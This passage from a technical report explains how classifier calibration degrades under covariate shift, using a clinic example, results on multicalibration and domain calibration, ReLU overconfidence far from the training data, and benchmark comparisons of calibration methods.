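| Constant | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.112 |
| Age | 0.20 (training) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Age | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Age | 0.04 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0 | 0.096 |

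Both models have an ECE of zero in training. After the shift towards old patients, the constant model is right only half the time but is still 80% confident. The age model also becomes less accurate, because old patients are harder to classify, but its average confidence falls by the same amount. It makes more predictions at 0.6 and fewer at 0.9, and its accuracy at each level still matches its confidence.

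The Brier score gets worse for both models. The age model's score rises by 0.09, entirely because the new patients are harder to predict. The constant model's score rises by 0.18, of which 0.09 comes from the same difficulty and 0.09 from calibration loss.

A shift can also make a model underconfident. If a university opens nearby and only 4% of patients are old, the constant model is right 88% of the time, but its confidence is still 0.8. In general, if a share q of patients is old, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.5 × (q − 0.2), which is zero only at the training mix, q = 0.2.

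Post-hoc recalibration cannot remove this weakness, because it still gives every input in a level set the same confidence. An engineer with new diagnoses could change the constant model's 0.2 to 0.5, but this would be correct only until the mix of patients changed again. Fitting the correction on training data would leave the output at 0.2, which is already the correct average there.

### The covariance formula

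For a model that is calibrated in training, the error after the shift has an exact formula. Weighting by the density ratio w(x) inside one level set gives

P_test(Y=1 | S=s) = E[w(X) Y | S=s] / E[w(X) | S=s]

where both expectations on the right are over the training distribution. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, proves this for any function of the inputs, and a classifier's score is one such function. Because the model is calibrated in training, s = E[Y | S=s]. Subtracting s from both sides gives

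P_test(Y=1 | S=s) − s = Cov(w(X), Y | S=s) / E[w(X) | S=s]

If, among patients with score s, those who become more common are ill more often than the rest, the covariance is positive and the score is too low. The denominator measures how much more common patients with this score have become overall.

The constant model has a single level set, so the denominator is 1. After the shift towards old patients, E[wY] is the new prevalence, 0.50, and E[w] × E[Y] is 1 × 0.2, so the covariance is 0.30, which matches the table. For the university, w is 0.2 for old patients and 1.2 for young ones, and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. In the age model, every level set contains a single age, so w is constant within it and the covariance is zero, even though the shift towards old patients makes their level set four times as common.

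The formula also applies to confidence if Y is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and s is the confidence. A negative covariance then means overconfidence, because the model is wrong more often on the inputs that have become more common than on others with the same confidence. Neural networks tend to make more mistakes on inputs that were rare in training, so a shift towards such inputs usually makes them overconfident.

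The overall calibration error weights each level set's error by how common the set is at test time. The denominators then cancel, leaving the average of |Cov(w(X), Y | S)| over the training distribution. A large shift therefore does no harm unless the density ratio w covaries with the label within level sets. The covariance cannot exceed the standard deviation of w within the level set multiplied by the standard deviation of p(y=1|x) there, so calibration carries over if either is zero. For the constant model these are 1.5 and 0.2, which gives a limit of 0.30. The error reaches this limit because there are only two ages, so the density ratio rises linearly with risk. The squared standard deviation of the risk, 0.04, is the grouping loss.

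### Shifts that leave calibration intact

A developer who does not know what shift to expect would like a score whose relation to the label stays the same under all of them. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that this holds for every covariate shift within the range of the training data if and only if p(y=1|x) is the same for all inputs with the same score. The "only if" half follows because a shift can leave only one group of training inputs, for example only old patients at a clinic. If the label frequency at each score stays the same under every such shift, then all groups of inputs with the same score must have the same label frequency.

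This condition is slightly weaker than the one given by Johansson and colleagues, who wrote that p(y|z) is preserved in general only if the function from x to z is invertible. Here, different inputs may get the same score as long as they have the same risk. But the condition is still strict. Tasche points out that if risk varies continuously, for example with exact age, no classifier that gives only two different scores can meet it.

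He illustrates the problem with a single measurement that averages 0 in healthy people and 1.5 in ill people. Values are normally distributed in both groups, and 30% of people are ill. A simple classifier labels everyone above some threshold as ill. When the average measurement in the population rises to 2.5, the frequencies of illness above and below the threshold no longer match those in training. This happens wherever the threshold is, because people just above it have a much lower risk than people far above it.

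One particular shift is easier to survive than all possible shifts. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state the necessary and sufficient condition for this case. The frequency of class k at score S is the same in training and test if and only if

E_train[p(y=k|X) | S] = E_test[p(y=k|X) | S]

They call this the expectation consistency condition. It follows almost immediately from the level-set average above, and for two classes it is equivalent to requiring zero covariance. S can be the whole list of class probabilities, the probability of one class, or only the confidence in the predicted class. With confidence alone, the level sets are larger because they combine inputs with different predicted classes.

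Dong and colleagues give an example in which the input is one number x, drawn from a normal distribution centred on −0.5 in training and 0.5 at test time. The model's score is 1 − x²/4 and the true probability is 1 − |x|/2. Both depend only on the distance from zero, so the inputs −1 and 1 both receive the score 0.75 and have a true probability of 0.5. In training, −1 is about 2.7 times as common as 1, and at test time 1 is about 2.7 times as common as −1, but half the inputs with that score are positive in both cases. The model is badly calibrated, since its score is 0.75 when the frequency is 0.5, but the shift makes it no worse. The condition preserves the calibration a model had in training, whether good or bad.

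Many earlier methods for calibration under covariate shift are designed to match the whole input distribution, usually by weighting. If p(x) is the same in training and test, then w = 1 everywhere and the condition holds. But the condition is much weaker than equality of p(x), because only one average per class has to agree in each level set. The distribution within the set can change, and so can the share of inputs that receive each score.

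Suppose another clinic also sees middle-aged patients, whose risk is 0.2. Its patients are 40% young, 50% middle-aged and 10% old, so its prevalence is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.20. If the middle-aged patients stop coming, 80% of the remaining patients are young and 20% are old. Prevalence is still 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, so the constant model remains calibrated. This is a coincidence, and another change in the patient mix could easily make the model miscalibrated.

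The condition is hard to check because it involves p(y|x) for individual inputs, and a developer who knew that would not need the classifier's scores. Dong and colleagues estimate p(y|x) by training an extra output layer on labelled training data, and they use the estimate in a loss function. The estimate is likely to be least accurate for inputs that were rare in training, which are often the ones that a shift makes common.

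### Calibration within overlapping subgroups

The requirement that all inputs in a level set have the same risk is too strict to verify for photographs or detailed medical records, because almost every input is unique. Multicalibration is a compromise that requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups, such as women, smokers and people over 65. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness criterion, to prevent predictions that are right overall but systematically wrong for a minority. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that it also protects against covariate shift.

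Their definition uses a class C of functions c(x) that assign a weight to each input. A subgroup is the special case in which the weight is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. A model f is multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every c in C,

|E[c(X) (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α

The link to covariate shift is that the density ratio w is also a function that assigns a weight to each input. If w belongs to C, the inequality holds for c = w, and weighting by w turns the training average into a test average:

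|E_test[Y − f(X)]| ≤ α

The average prediction on the test distribution is therefore within α of the true prevalence. The developer can train such a model without test data and without knowing which shift will occur, as long as the shift's density ratio is in C. If C contains only an approximation to w, the possible error grows with the distance between the approximation and w. The result also assumes that p(y|x) is unchanged.

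The constant model fails this test in the clinic, because the expectation is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.08 when c is 1 for old patients and 0 for young ones. Kim and colleagues use an algorithm called MCBoost, which searches C for a function with such a violation, adjusts the predictions to reduce it, and repeats until it finds no violation above the tolerance. If the two groups were young and old patients and the tolerance were close to zero, MCBoost would turn the constant model into the age model.

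This definition guarantees only correct averages. Kim and colleagues note that it is the weaker of two variants and is often called multiaccuracy. The stronger variant, which applies the same test separately at each score, transfers calibration. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that if a model passes the test in training for the right products of density ratios and other functions, it remains multicalibrated for those other functions after the shift. The tolerance increases by an amount proportional to the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest one in the class.

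The guarantee is weak for rare groups. If the test distribution consists entirely of one training subgroup, the error could be as large as the tolerance divided by that group's share of the training data. With a tolerance of 0.005 and a subgroup that makes up 2% of the data, that limit is 0.25.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach by using one American health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another, whose participants were younger and more often white. Each survey had about 20,000 participants. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second. An ordinary random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) missed the second figure by 1.1 percentage points, and a multicalibrated version missed it by 0.5. Weighting the first survey by an estimated density ratio, which requires data from the second, gave an error of 2.4 points.

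The results for subgroups were mixed. Multicalibration reduced the random forest's error from 6.0 to 1.8 points for people aged 18 to 24, but increased it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for those aged 75 and over. These are errors in average mortality, so they test only the weaker guarantee, not whether people with a predicted risk of 30% died 30% of the time.

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues showed how much the choice of C matters. They created artificial shifts of increasing strength in survey data on voting. A model that used decision trees to search for violations had small errors when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but considerable errors when a logistic regression had generated it. A developer who does not know the future shift has to guess which class of functions will contain it, and a larger class needs more data.

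Kim and colleagues say that multicalibration involves no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because perfect predictions are always multicalibrated, but there can be one when data are limited. In simulations by Ye and Li, using more groups and finer score ranges improved calibration but could slightly increase prediction error, particularly when it divided the data into many small cells. Multicalibration still improved the initial model's accuracy, though by less than ordinary boosting, which aims only at accuracy. In the same simulations, random forests often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger errors within subgroups, so subgroups need to be checked even when overall accuracy is high.

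If p(y|x) changes as well, groups defined by inputs alone are not enough. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the theory to this case, but the class must then contain density ratios that depend on both input and label. According to the paper, changes in p(y|x) are especially common in tabular data, where relevant variables are often missing.

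### Calibration across several training domains

Training data often come from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals, so calibration can be checked in each domain without anyone having to choose subgroups. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose that a model should be calibrated in each domain separately. In their example, a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of such patients, the score is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But because the illness rate at that score differs between the two hospitals, it is doubtful that the score will be calibrated in a third.

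A model that is calibrated in every training domain is also calibrated in any mixture of them, because the frequency at score s is s in each part of the mixture. Sometimes it is also calibrated outside those mixtures. Suppose patients are either young or old, and one clinic has 20% old patients while another has 80%. A score shared by young and old patients would correspond to different frequencies in the two clinics. A model calibrated in both must therefore give the two ages different scores, and it will stay calibrated at any mix of ages, including a clinic with only old patients.

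With three age groups, calibration at two clinics may not be enough to ensure calibration at a third. The constant model is calibrated at a clinic whose patients are 40% young, 50% middle-aged and 10% old, and at one whose patients are 80% young and 20% old, since prevalence is 20% at each. At a clinic with only old patients, the model would still predict 20%, but 60% would be ill. The more ways inputs can vary, the more domains it takes to rule out such coincidences.

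Wald and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. Some of the features are spurious, meaning their relation to the label differs between domains. For example, the marks technicians put on X-rays may be associated with illness in one hospital but not in another. If there are d spurious features, a classifier that is calibrated in more than 2d domains must ignore all of them, except in degenerate cases, and is then calibrated in every other domain of the same type. This result covers more than covariate shift, because p(y|x) can change between domains when x includes the spurious features. But a model with 100 spurious features would need at least 201 training domains, which few datasets have.

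If all domains have the same prevalence, a model that always predicts that prevalence is calibrated in every domain. Wald and colleagues therefore combine a penalty for calibration error in each domain with an ordinary training loss.

They tested the penalty on real data from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts between places and populations. On satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%, a gain much larger than the variation between training runs. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but the standard deviation over four runs of the original model was 14.4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In another test, on handwritten digits with misleading colours, models with lower average ECE across the training domains were more accurate on the test data (correlation −0.92).

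These results concern accuracy in new domains, so they are only indirect evidence that calibration carries over. Wald and colleagues assume linear models and unlimited data in their theorems, which they describe as motivation for the method rather than a full justification. They also expect the method to fail in some cases.

Adding groups or domains would not help with inputs absent from the training data, such as the first children the clinic sees. A model could pass every subgroup and domain test regardless of the scores it gave those inputs.

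## Why networks are wrong and confident where training data are scarce

Neural networks make more mistakes on inputs that were rare in training, and their confidence often does not fall to match. There are three main reasons. A model can be too simple to fit the relation between input and label everywhere, and training then leaves the largest errors on rare inputs. Many models can fit the training data equally well but disagree about rare inputs. A network's logits can also keep growing as inputs move away from the training data, which drives its confidence towards 100%.

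### Models too simple to fit everywhere

Training a classifier on log loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the parameters that make the training labels most probable. Suppose that for some input the true probability of illness is q and the model's probability is p. The expected log loss for that input is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H + D

H is the entropy of the label, which is the loss that remains even if p equals q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

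D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. H does not depend on the model, so with unlimited data, training minimises the average of D over the training distribution. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on covariate shift, draw out what this means for a model family that contains the true p(y|x). The true model makes D zero for every input, so it has the lowest expected loss whatever the mix of inputs. A family that does not contain the truth is misspecified. Its best model has to be wrong somewhere, and errors on rare inputs add little to the average.

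Suppose the clinic has young, middle-aged and old patients with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. An engineer codes age as x = 0, 1 or 2 and fits a logistic regression, ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The true log-odds are −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41, which do not lie on a straight line, so no choice of a and b is right for all three ages. The best fit depends on the training mix:

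| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Fitted risk if 49% are young, 49% middle-aged and 2% old | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Fitted risk if 10% are young, 10% middle-aged and 80% old | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

With few old patients in training, the model predicts with confidence 0.58 that an old patient is healthy, but only 40% of old patients are. This error of 18 percentage points adds 0.0013 to the average loss. At the best fit in this example, each group's error multiplied by its share of the data is the same for young and old patients. Young patients are 24.5 times as common, so the error for old patients is 24.5 times as large.

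The model's ECE is 0.014 in training but would be 0.18 if all patients were old. Unlike the constant model, this model gives each age its own score, so patients with the same score have the same risk. The model was already miscalibrated for old patients in training, but there were too few of them to raise the ECE much.

A misspecified classifier can also favour the less likely class. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) uses an example with two features in which the true log-odds of the positive class are 2x₁ where x₂ is positive and 2(x₁ + x₂) where it is negative. About 98% of the training inputs have a positive x₂, while the test inputs are centred on x₂ = −1. A logistic regression that fitted the region with positive x₂ perfectly would predict log-odds of 2x₁ everywhere. It would predict the positive class with confidence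 0.73 at the point (0.5, −1), where the true probability of that class is 0.27.

Held-out training data do little to reveal such errors. In another example from the same paper, the true function falls until about x = 1.4 and then rises. Training inputs are centred on 1 and test inputs on 2, so a straight line fitted to the training points keeps falling where the function rises. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller fitted several lines, giving different amounts of extra weight to training points that resembled test inputs. When they chose among the lines by ordinary cross-validation, which scores each model on held-out training data, the mean test error was 0.356, whereas the best choices would have given 0.069.

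### What a correctly specified model guarantees

Shimodaira showed in 2000 that a correctly specified model needs no correction for covariate shift in the limit of unlimited data, because ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the true p(y|x) and no weighted version is more efficient. If the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood generally does not converge to the model's best fit for the test distribution, but it does if each training example is weighted by the ratio of its test density to its training density.

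Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the first result to limited data and to every possible algorithm. They proved that, given enough training examples, the test loss exceeds that of the true model by at most

c × Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and c a constant. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. Roughly, I_S describes how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and I_T describes how much the test loss depends on it. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. Ge and colleagues also proved that no algorithm using only the training data can have a worst-case error that is lower by more than a constant factor. The result does not require a limit on the density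 ratio.

But the error can still grow with the shift. Take a linear regression with d features whose training values are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the test inputs have the same variance but a mean that lies a distance r from zero, the trace is r² + d. With ten features, it rises from 10 without a shift to 110 at r = 10, so the bound on the error is 11 times as high. The guarantee also requires more examples as the shift grows, on the order of d³ for large shifts.

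In logistic regression, a shift can increase the error even along a direction that has no effect on the label. Maximum likelihood does not use the fact that the true coefficient is zero, so its estimate is usually slightly different from zero. If the estimate is 0.05, moving 40 units in that direction adds 2 to the log-odds, and the model confidently predicts a probability of 0.88 where the true probability is 0.5.

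Some researchers conclude that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, reply that overly complex models have a huge variance, so engineers need a model that is complex enough but not too complex. Networks have grown enormously since then and often predict well, which weakens this objection, and Ge and colleagues consider modern large models approximately well specified. But their proof assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the training inputs carry information about every parameter. A large network generally meets neither condition, because many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well.

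### Models that agree on common inputs and disagree on rare ones

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 give growth of 0.2 per day, but at the peak, 30% of the population is infected with the first pair of values and 1.5% with the second.

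Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs at best weakly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

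Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. Two of them had nearly identical reliability diagrams for each of the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different ones for a fifth, unseen type. Checking calibration on the first four types would not have shown which classifier to use with the fifth.

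A single network's softmax output doesn't show this disagreement, because it comes from one set of weights. Suppose one network gives an unusual scan a 0.95 probability of disease, and another, equally good network gives it 0.05. A doctor who saw both outputs could tell that the training data don't settle the diagnosis, but a doctor who saw only one would see a confident prediction. Both networks have a confidence of 0.95, but only one can be right, so if they disagreed like this on every unusual scan, their average accuracy on those scans would be 50%.

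Ensembles reveal some of this epistemic uncertainty by comparing several networks. Bayesian methods average over many possible settings of the weights, but they conventionally start from a fixed prior, which does not account for how far the new inputs are from the training data (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*).

*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) examines where in a network uncertainty arises, using dropout, which randomly switches off units, to measure how much predictions vary. The training sample, drawn from a cohort of same-sex twins, was artificially biased. For people in sparsely covered regions, the variance due to the layers that build the network's internal representation rose, while the variance due to the output layers stayed flat. This suggests that the problem lies mainly in how networks represent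 unusual inputs, although the evidence comes from only one dataset with an artificial shift.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

The shape of the function a network computes becomes important outside the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) in their hidden layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

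For any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. While this pattern stays the same, every layer only takes weighted sums and adds constants, so the whole network is one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides and uses one formula in each. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling layers preserve this structure.

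The training data determine where a network's function bends. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted a network with 12 hidden units to the curve x². When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12. The improvement came mainly from putting the bends in better places. Beyond the last training point, no data determine where the function should bend, and after its last bend it continues in a straight line.

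In a classifier, these straight lines are the logits. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the first class's logit exceeds the second's by 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x), the gap is 2x. The confidence for positive x is 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and above 0.997 at x = 3. If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, no data support the second figure, which comes only from extending the straight line.

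### The theorem on high confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that nearly all ReLU classifiers make such predictions. The theorem assumes that no two classes have logits with the same slopes in any region where the network is linear. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, the network's confidence on the scaled input αx approaches 1 as α grows.

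The proof follows the straight ray of points αx as α increases. The regions are convex, so once the ray has left one it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that region the logits are αVx + a, and V and a no longer change. Let k be the class whose logit grows fastest. Its lead over another class l is

α (vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

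where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The first term grows in proportion to α and the second is fixed, so the lead over every other class grows without limit and softmax pushes the confidence towards 1. Two classes can tie for the fastest growth, but only for a negligible set of inputs.

Temperature scaling delays this but does not prevent it. Dividing the logits by T changes the gap from 2x to 2x/T, so the network reaches the same confidence at T times the distance:

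| Input | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| x = 3 | 0.9975 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| x = 30 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.9975 |

A high enough T would keep confidence low at any given distance from the training data, but it would also make the network badly underconfident on familiar inputs. Hein and colleagues add that letting the classifier reject uncertain inputs does not help either, because it assigns high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

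High confidence far from the data can be correct. In the example with two features, the true log-odds are 2x₁ in the upper half, so a confidence above 0.997 would be correct there at x₁ = 3. But the network's confidence approaches 1 whether or not the true probability does.

### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

Other kinds of network behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training points xᵢ:

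zₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Each term shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the training points, every logit is close to zero and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, confidence cannot exceed 0.55 at distances above about 2.16.

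Low confidence can also be wrong. Under covariate shift, the right probability for an input is p(y|x), which may be close to 1 even far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a rippling function that follows an exact rule. A model that recovered the rule could compute 56.3% of the distant answers from the training data alone, but uncertainty measures based on distance ranked these answers as the most uncertain. RBF networks protect against unfounded confidence, but they also treat every distant input as unknown.

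An engineer can also keep a standard network's logits from growing without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence approaches 1 only if the gap between the largest logit and every other logit grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this by rescaling a layer's values separately for each input, which limits the size of later values. Batch normalisation may not, because it controls the size of the logits on the training set but not on test inputs far from it.

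Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. With a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output, averaged over random starting weights, stays within a fixed limit for every input. Without layer normalisation, the output grows indefinitely for some training sets. In their experiments, the predictions of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

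These results matter for current models because transformers, which underlie most language models, generally use layer normalisation or a close variant. But a limit on the logits does not guarantee low confidence, since a logit gap capped at 6 still allows a confidence of 0.9975.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not necessarily help. Rocha and colleagues found that the errors of a network using GELU, a common smooth alternative, grew on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

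### Evidence from real images

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range and cannot be scaled up forever. To test how well this limit protects against high confidence, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset, and most of the resulting images had pixel values above the allowed maximum. When they moved these values back into the allowed range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

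So the limits on pixel values do not rule out unfounded confidence. But noise images are out-of-distribution inputs, not examples of covariate shift. Networks behaved differently when Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested them on eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs, drawings in place of photographs, and product reviews by new users. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant, which for classifiers was close to the class frequencies in the training data.

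Kang and colleagues explain this by the size of the internal features. A trained network's weights respond mainly to patterns found in the training data. Unfamiliar images match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed constants added at each layer determine most of the output. Multiplying an image by a large number makes the signal larger instead, so the two findings are compatible. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people design to fool a network.

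Moving towards the training class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs does not make a network calibrated, because its accuracy also falls and can fall faster than its confidence. A network that predicted exactly those frequencies would behave like the clinic's constant model, which is miscalibrated whenever prevalence changes. Its confidence can also be high. If 95% of the training scans are healthy, the network would move towards predicting "healthy" with confidence 0.95 on scans from an unfamiliar machine. With 1,000 equally common classes, its confidence would move towards 0.001.

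These studies suggest where each of the three causes matters, but they do not rank them. Logits that grow without limit seem unlikely to be the main cause of errors on ordinary photographs. They are a more serious risk for measurements without a fixed range, especially in networks without layer normalisation.

Disagreement between networks can explain many of their errors, but not all of them. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings. Two copies disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Whenever they disagreed, at least one was wrong. They agreed on the other 49.1%, but their mean accuracy was only 25.9%, so they must have chosen the same wrong class for at least 23% of the photographs.

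A larger network that had first trained on 300 million images was right on 52.0% of the ObjectNet photographs, and pairs of copies disagreed on 25.3%. Better training halved the disagreement, but by the same calculation the copies still agreed on a wrong class for at least 22.7% of the photographs. These shared errors must come from something the copies have in common, such as the design of the network or the choice of training images, so comparing copies that differ only in their random seed would not reveal them.

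## How far calibration degrades in experiments

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on shifted data and found that calibration got worse with every method as the test data moved further from the training data. Later experiments, however, found that some recent image classifiers become better calibrated under moderate shift, and that language models can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. These results are consistent when the direction of the calibration error is considered as well as its size.

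### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues trained residual networks on two sets of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the test images at five levels of intensity. This gave 80 corrupted copies of each test set.

They compared a plain network with several alternatives. They fitted the temperature T for temperature scaling on undamaged held-out images. Their deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout averages many predictions, each made with different units switched off. A version that needs less computation switches off only units that feed the last layer. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE across the damaged copies.

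| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ECE of 0.288 is very large. A classifier with an average confidence of 90% would have that ECE if it were right about 61% of the time.

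Temperature scaling worked almost as well as the ensemble on the median corrupted copy of CIFAR-10, but fell well behind on more heavily corrupted images. On ImageNet, it removed less than a third of the plain network's median calibration error, while the ensemble removed about two-thirds. Temperature scaling lowered the median Brier score on ImageNet only from 0.733 to 0.726. Most of that score is refinement loss, which rescaling cannot remove.

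The ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. Ovadia and colleagues also trained single networks with twice as many filters, and under medium and heavy damage these were no more accurate or better calibrated than the smaller networks.

The methods ranked in mostly the same order across datasets, including a genomics experiment, except on handwritten digits. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. Ovadia and colleagues found this method difficult to get working on larger problems such as ImageNet.

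Temperature scaling made calibration worse in one experiment, where models predicted whether a user would click on an online advertisement. The dataset had 37 million examples, about a quarter of them clicks. To create a shift, the researchers replaced each categorical feature with a random value with some fixed probability. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and made the Brier score slightly worse. This may be because the fitted T was below 1, which would have raised the model's confidence just before the data became less informative. The ensemble did not improve ECE (0.100), although it had the best median Brier score. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 0.085.

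### Which shifts in the benchmark are covariate shift

The damaged photographs are close to covariate shift as long as the object remains recognisable, and so are slightly rotated digits. But large rotations change p(y|x), because a 6 turned halfway round looks like a 9.

The benchmark's text experiment used posts from 20 newsgroups, online discussion forums on different topics. Ovadia and colleagues trained on posts from ten of them and called posts from the other ten "shifted". In this report's terms, those posts are out-of-distribution inputs, so they don't test calibration.

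The advertising experiment changed the relation between input and label. Suppose 1,000 advertisers are equally common in the data, and users click on 60% of one advertiser's ads but only 25% of ads overall. If the researchers replace half of all advertiser names at random, about half the records that now show this name really belong to the advertiser. The click rate among records with the name is then about

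0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425

A model that had learned the exact click rate for every advertiser would still predict a click with confidence 0.6, and would be right only 42.5% of the time. Covariate shift alone could not miscalibrate a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly, but corrupted records can, so the advertising result is evidence about corrupted records.

### Newer image classifiers that start out underconfident

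The networks in the 2019 benchmark were mostly of one type, and image classifiers have changed since. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the newest classifiers, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that shift damaged their calibration less than that of older models. Hekler and colleagues tested whether, among later models, the more accurate ones were still better calibrated.

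In one comparison on ordinary ImageNet photographs, three newer classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were more accurate than three established ones (ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer) but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. The Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038, compared with 0.094 for the more accurate ConvNeXt. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was only about 77%.

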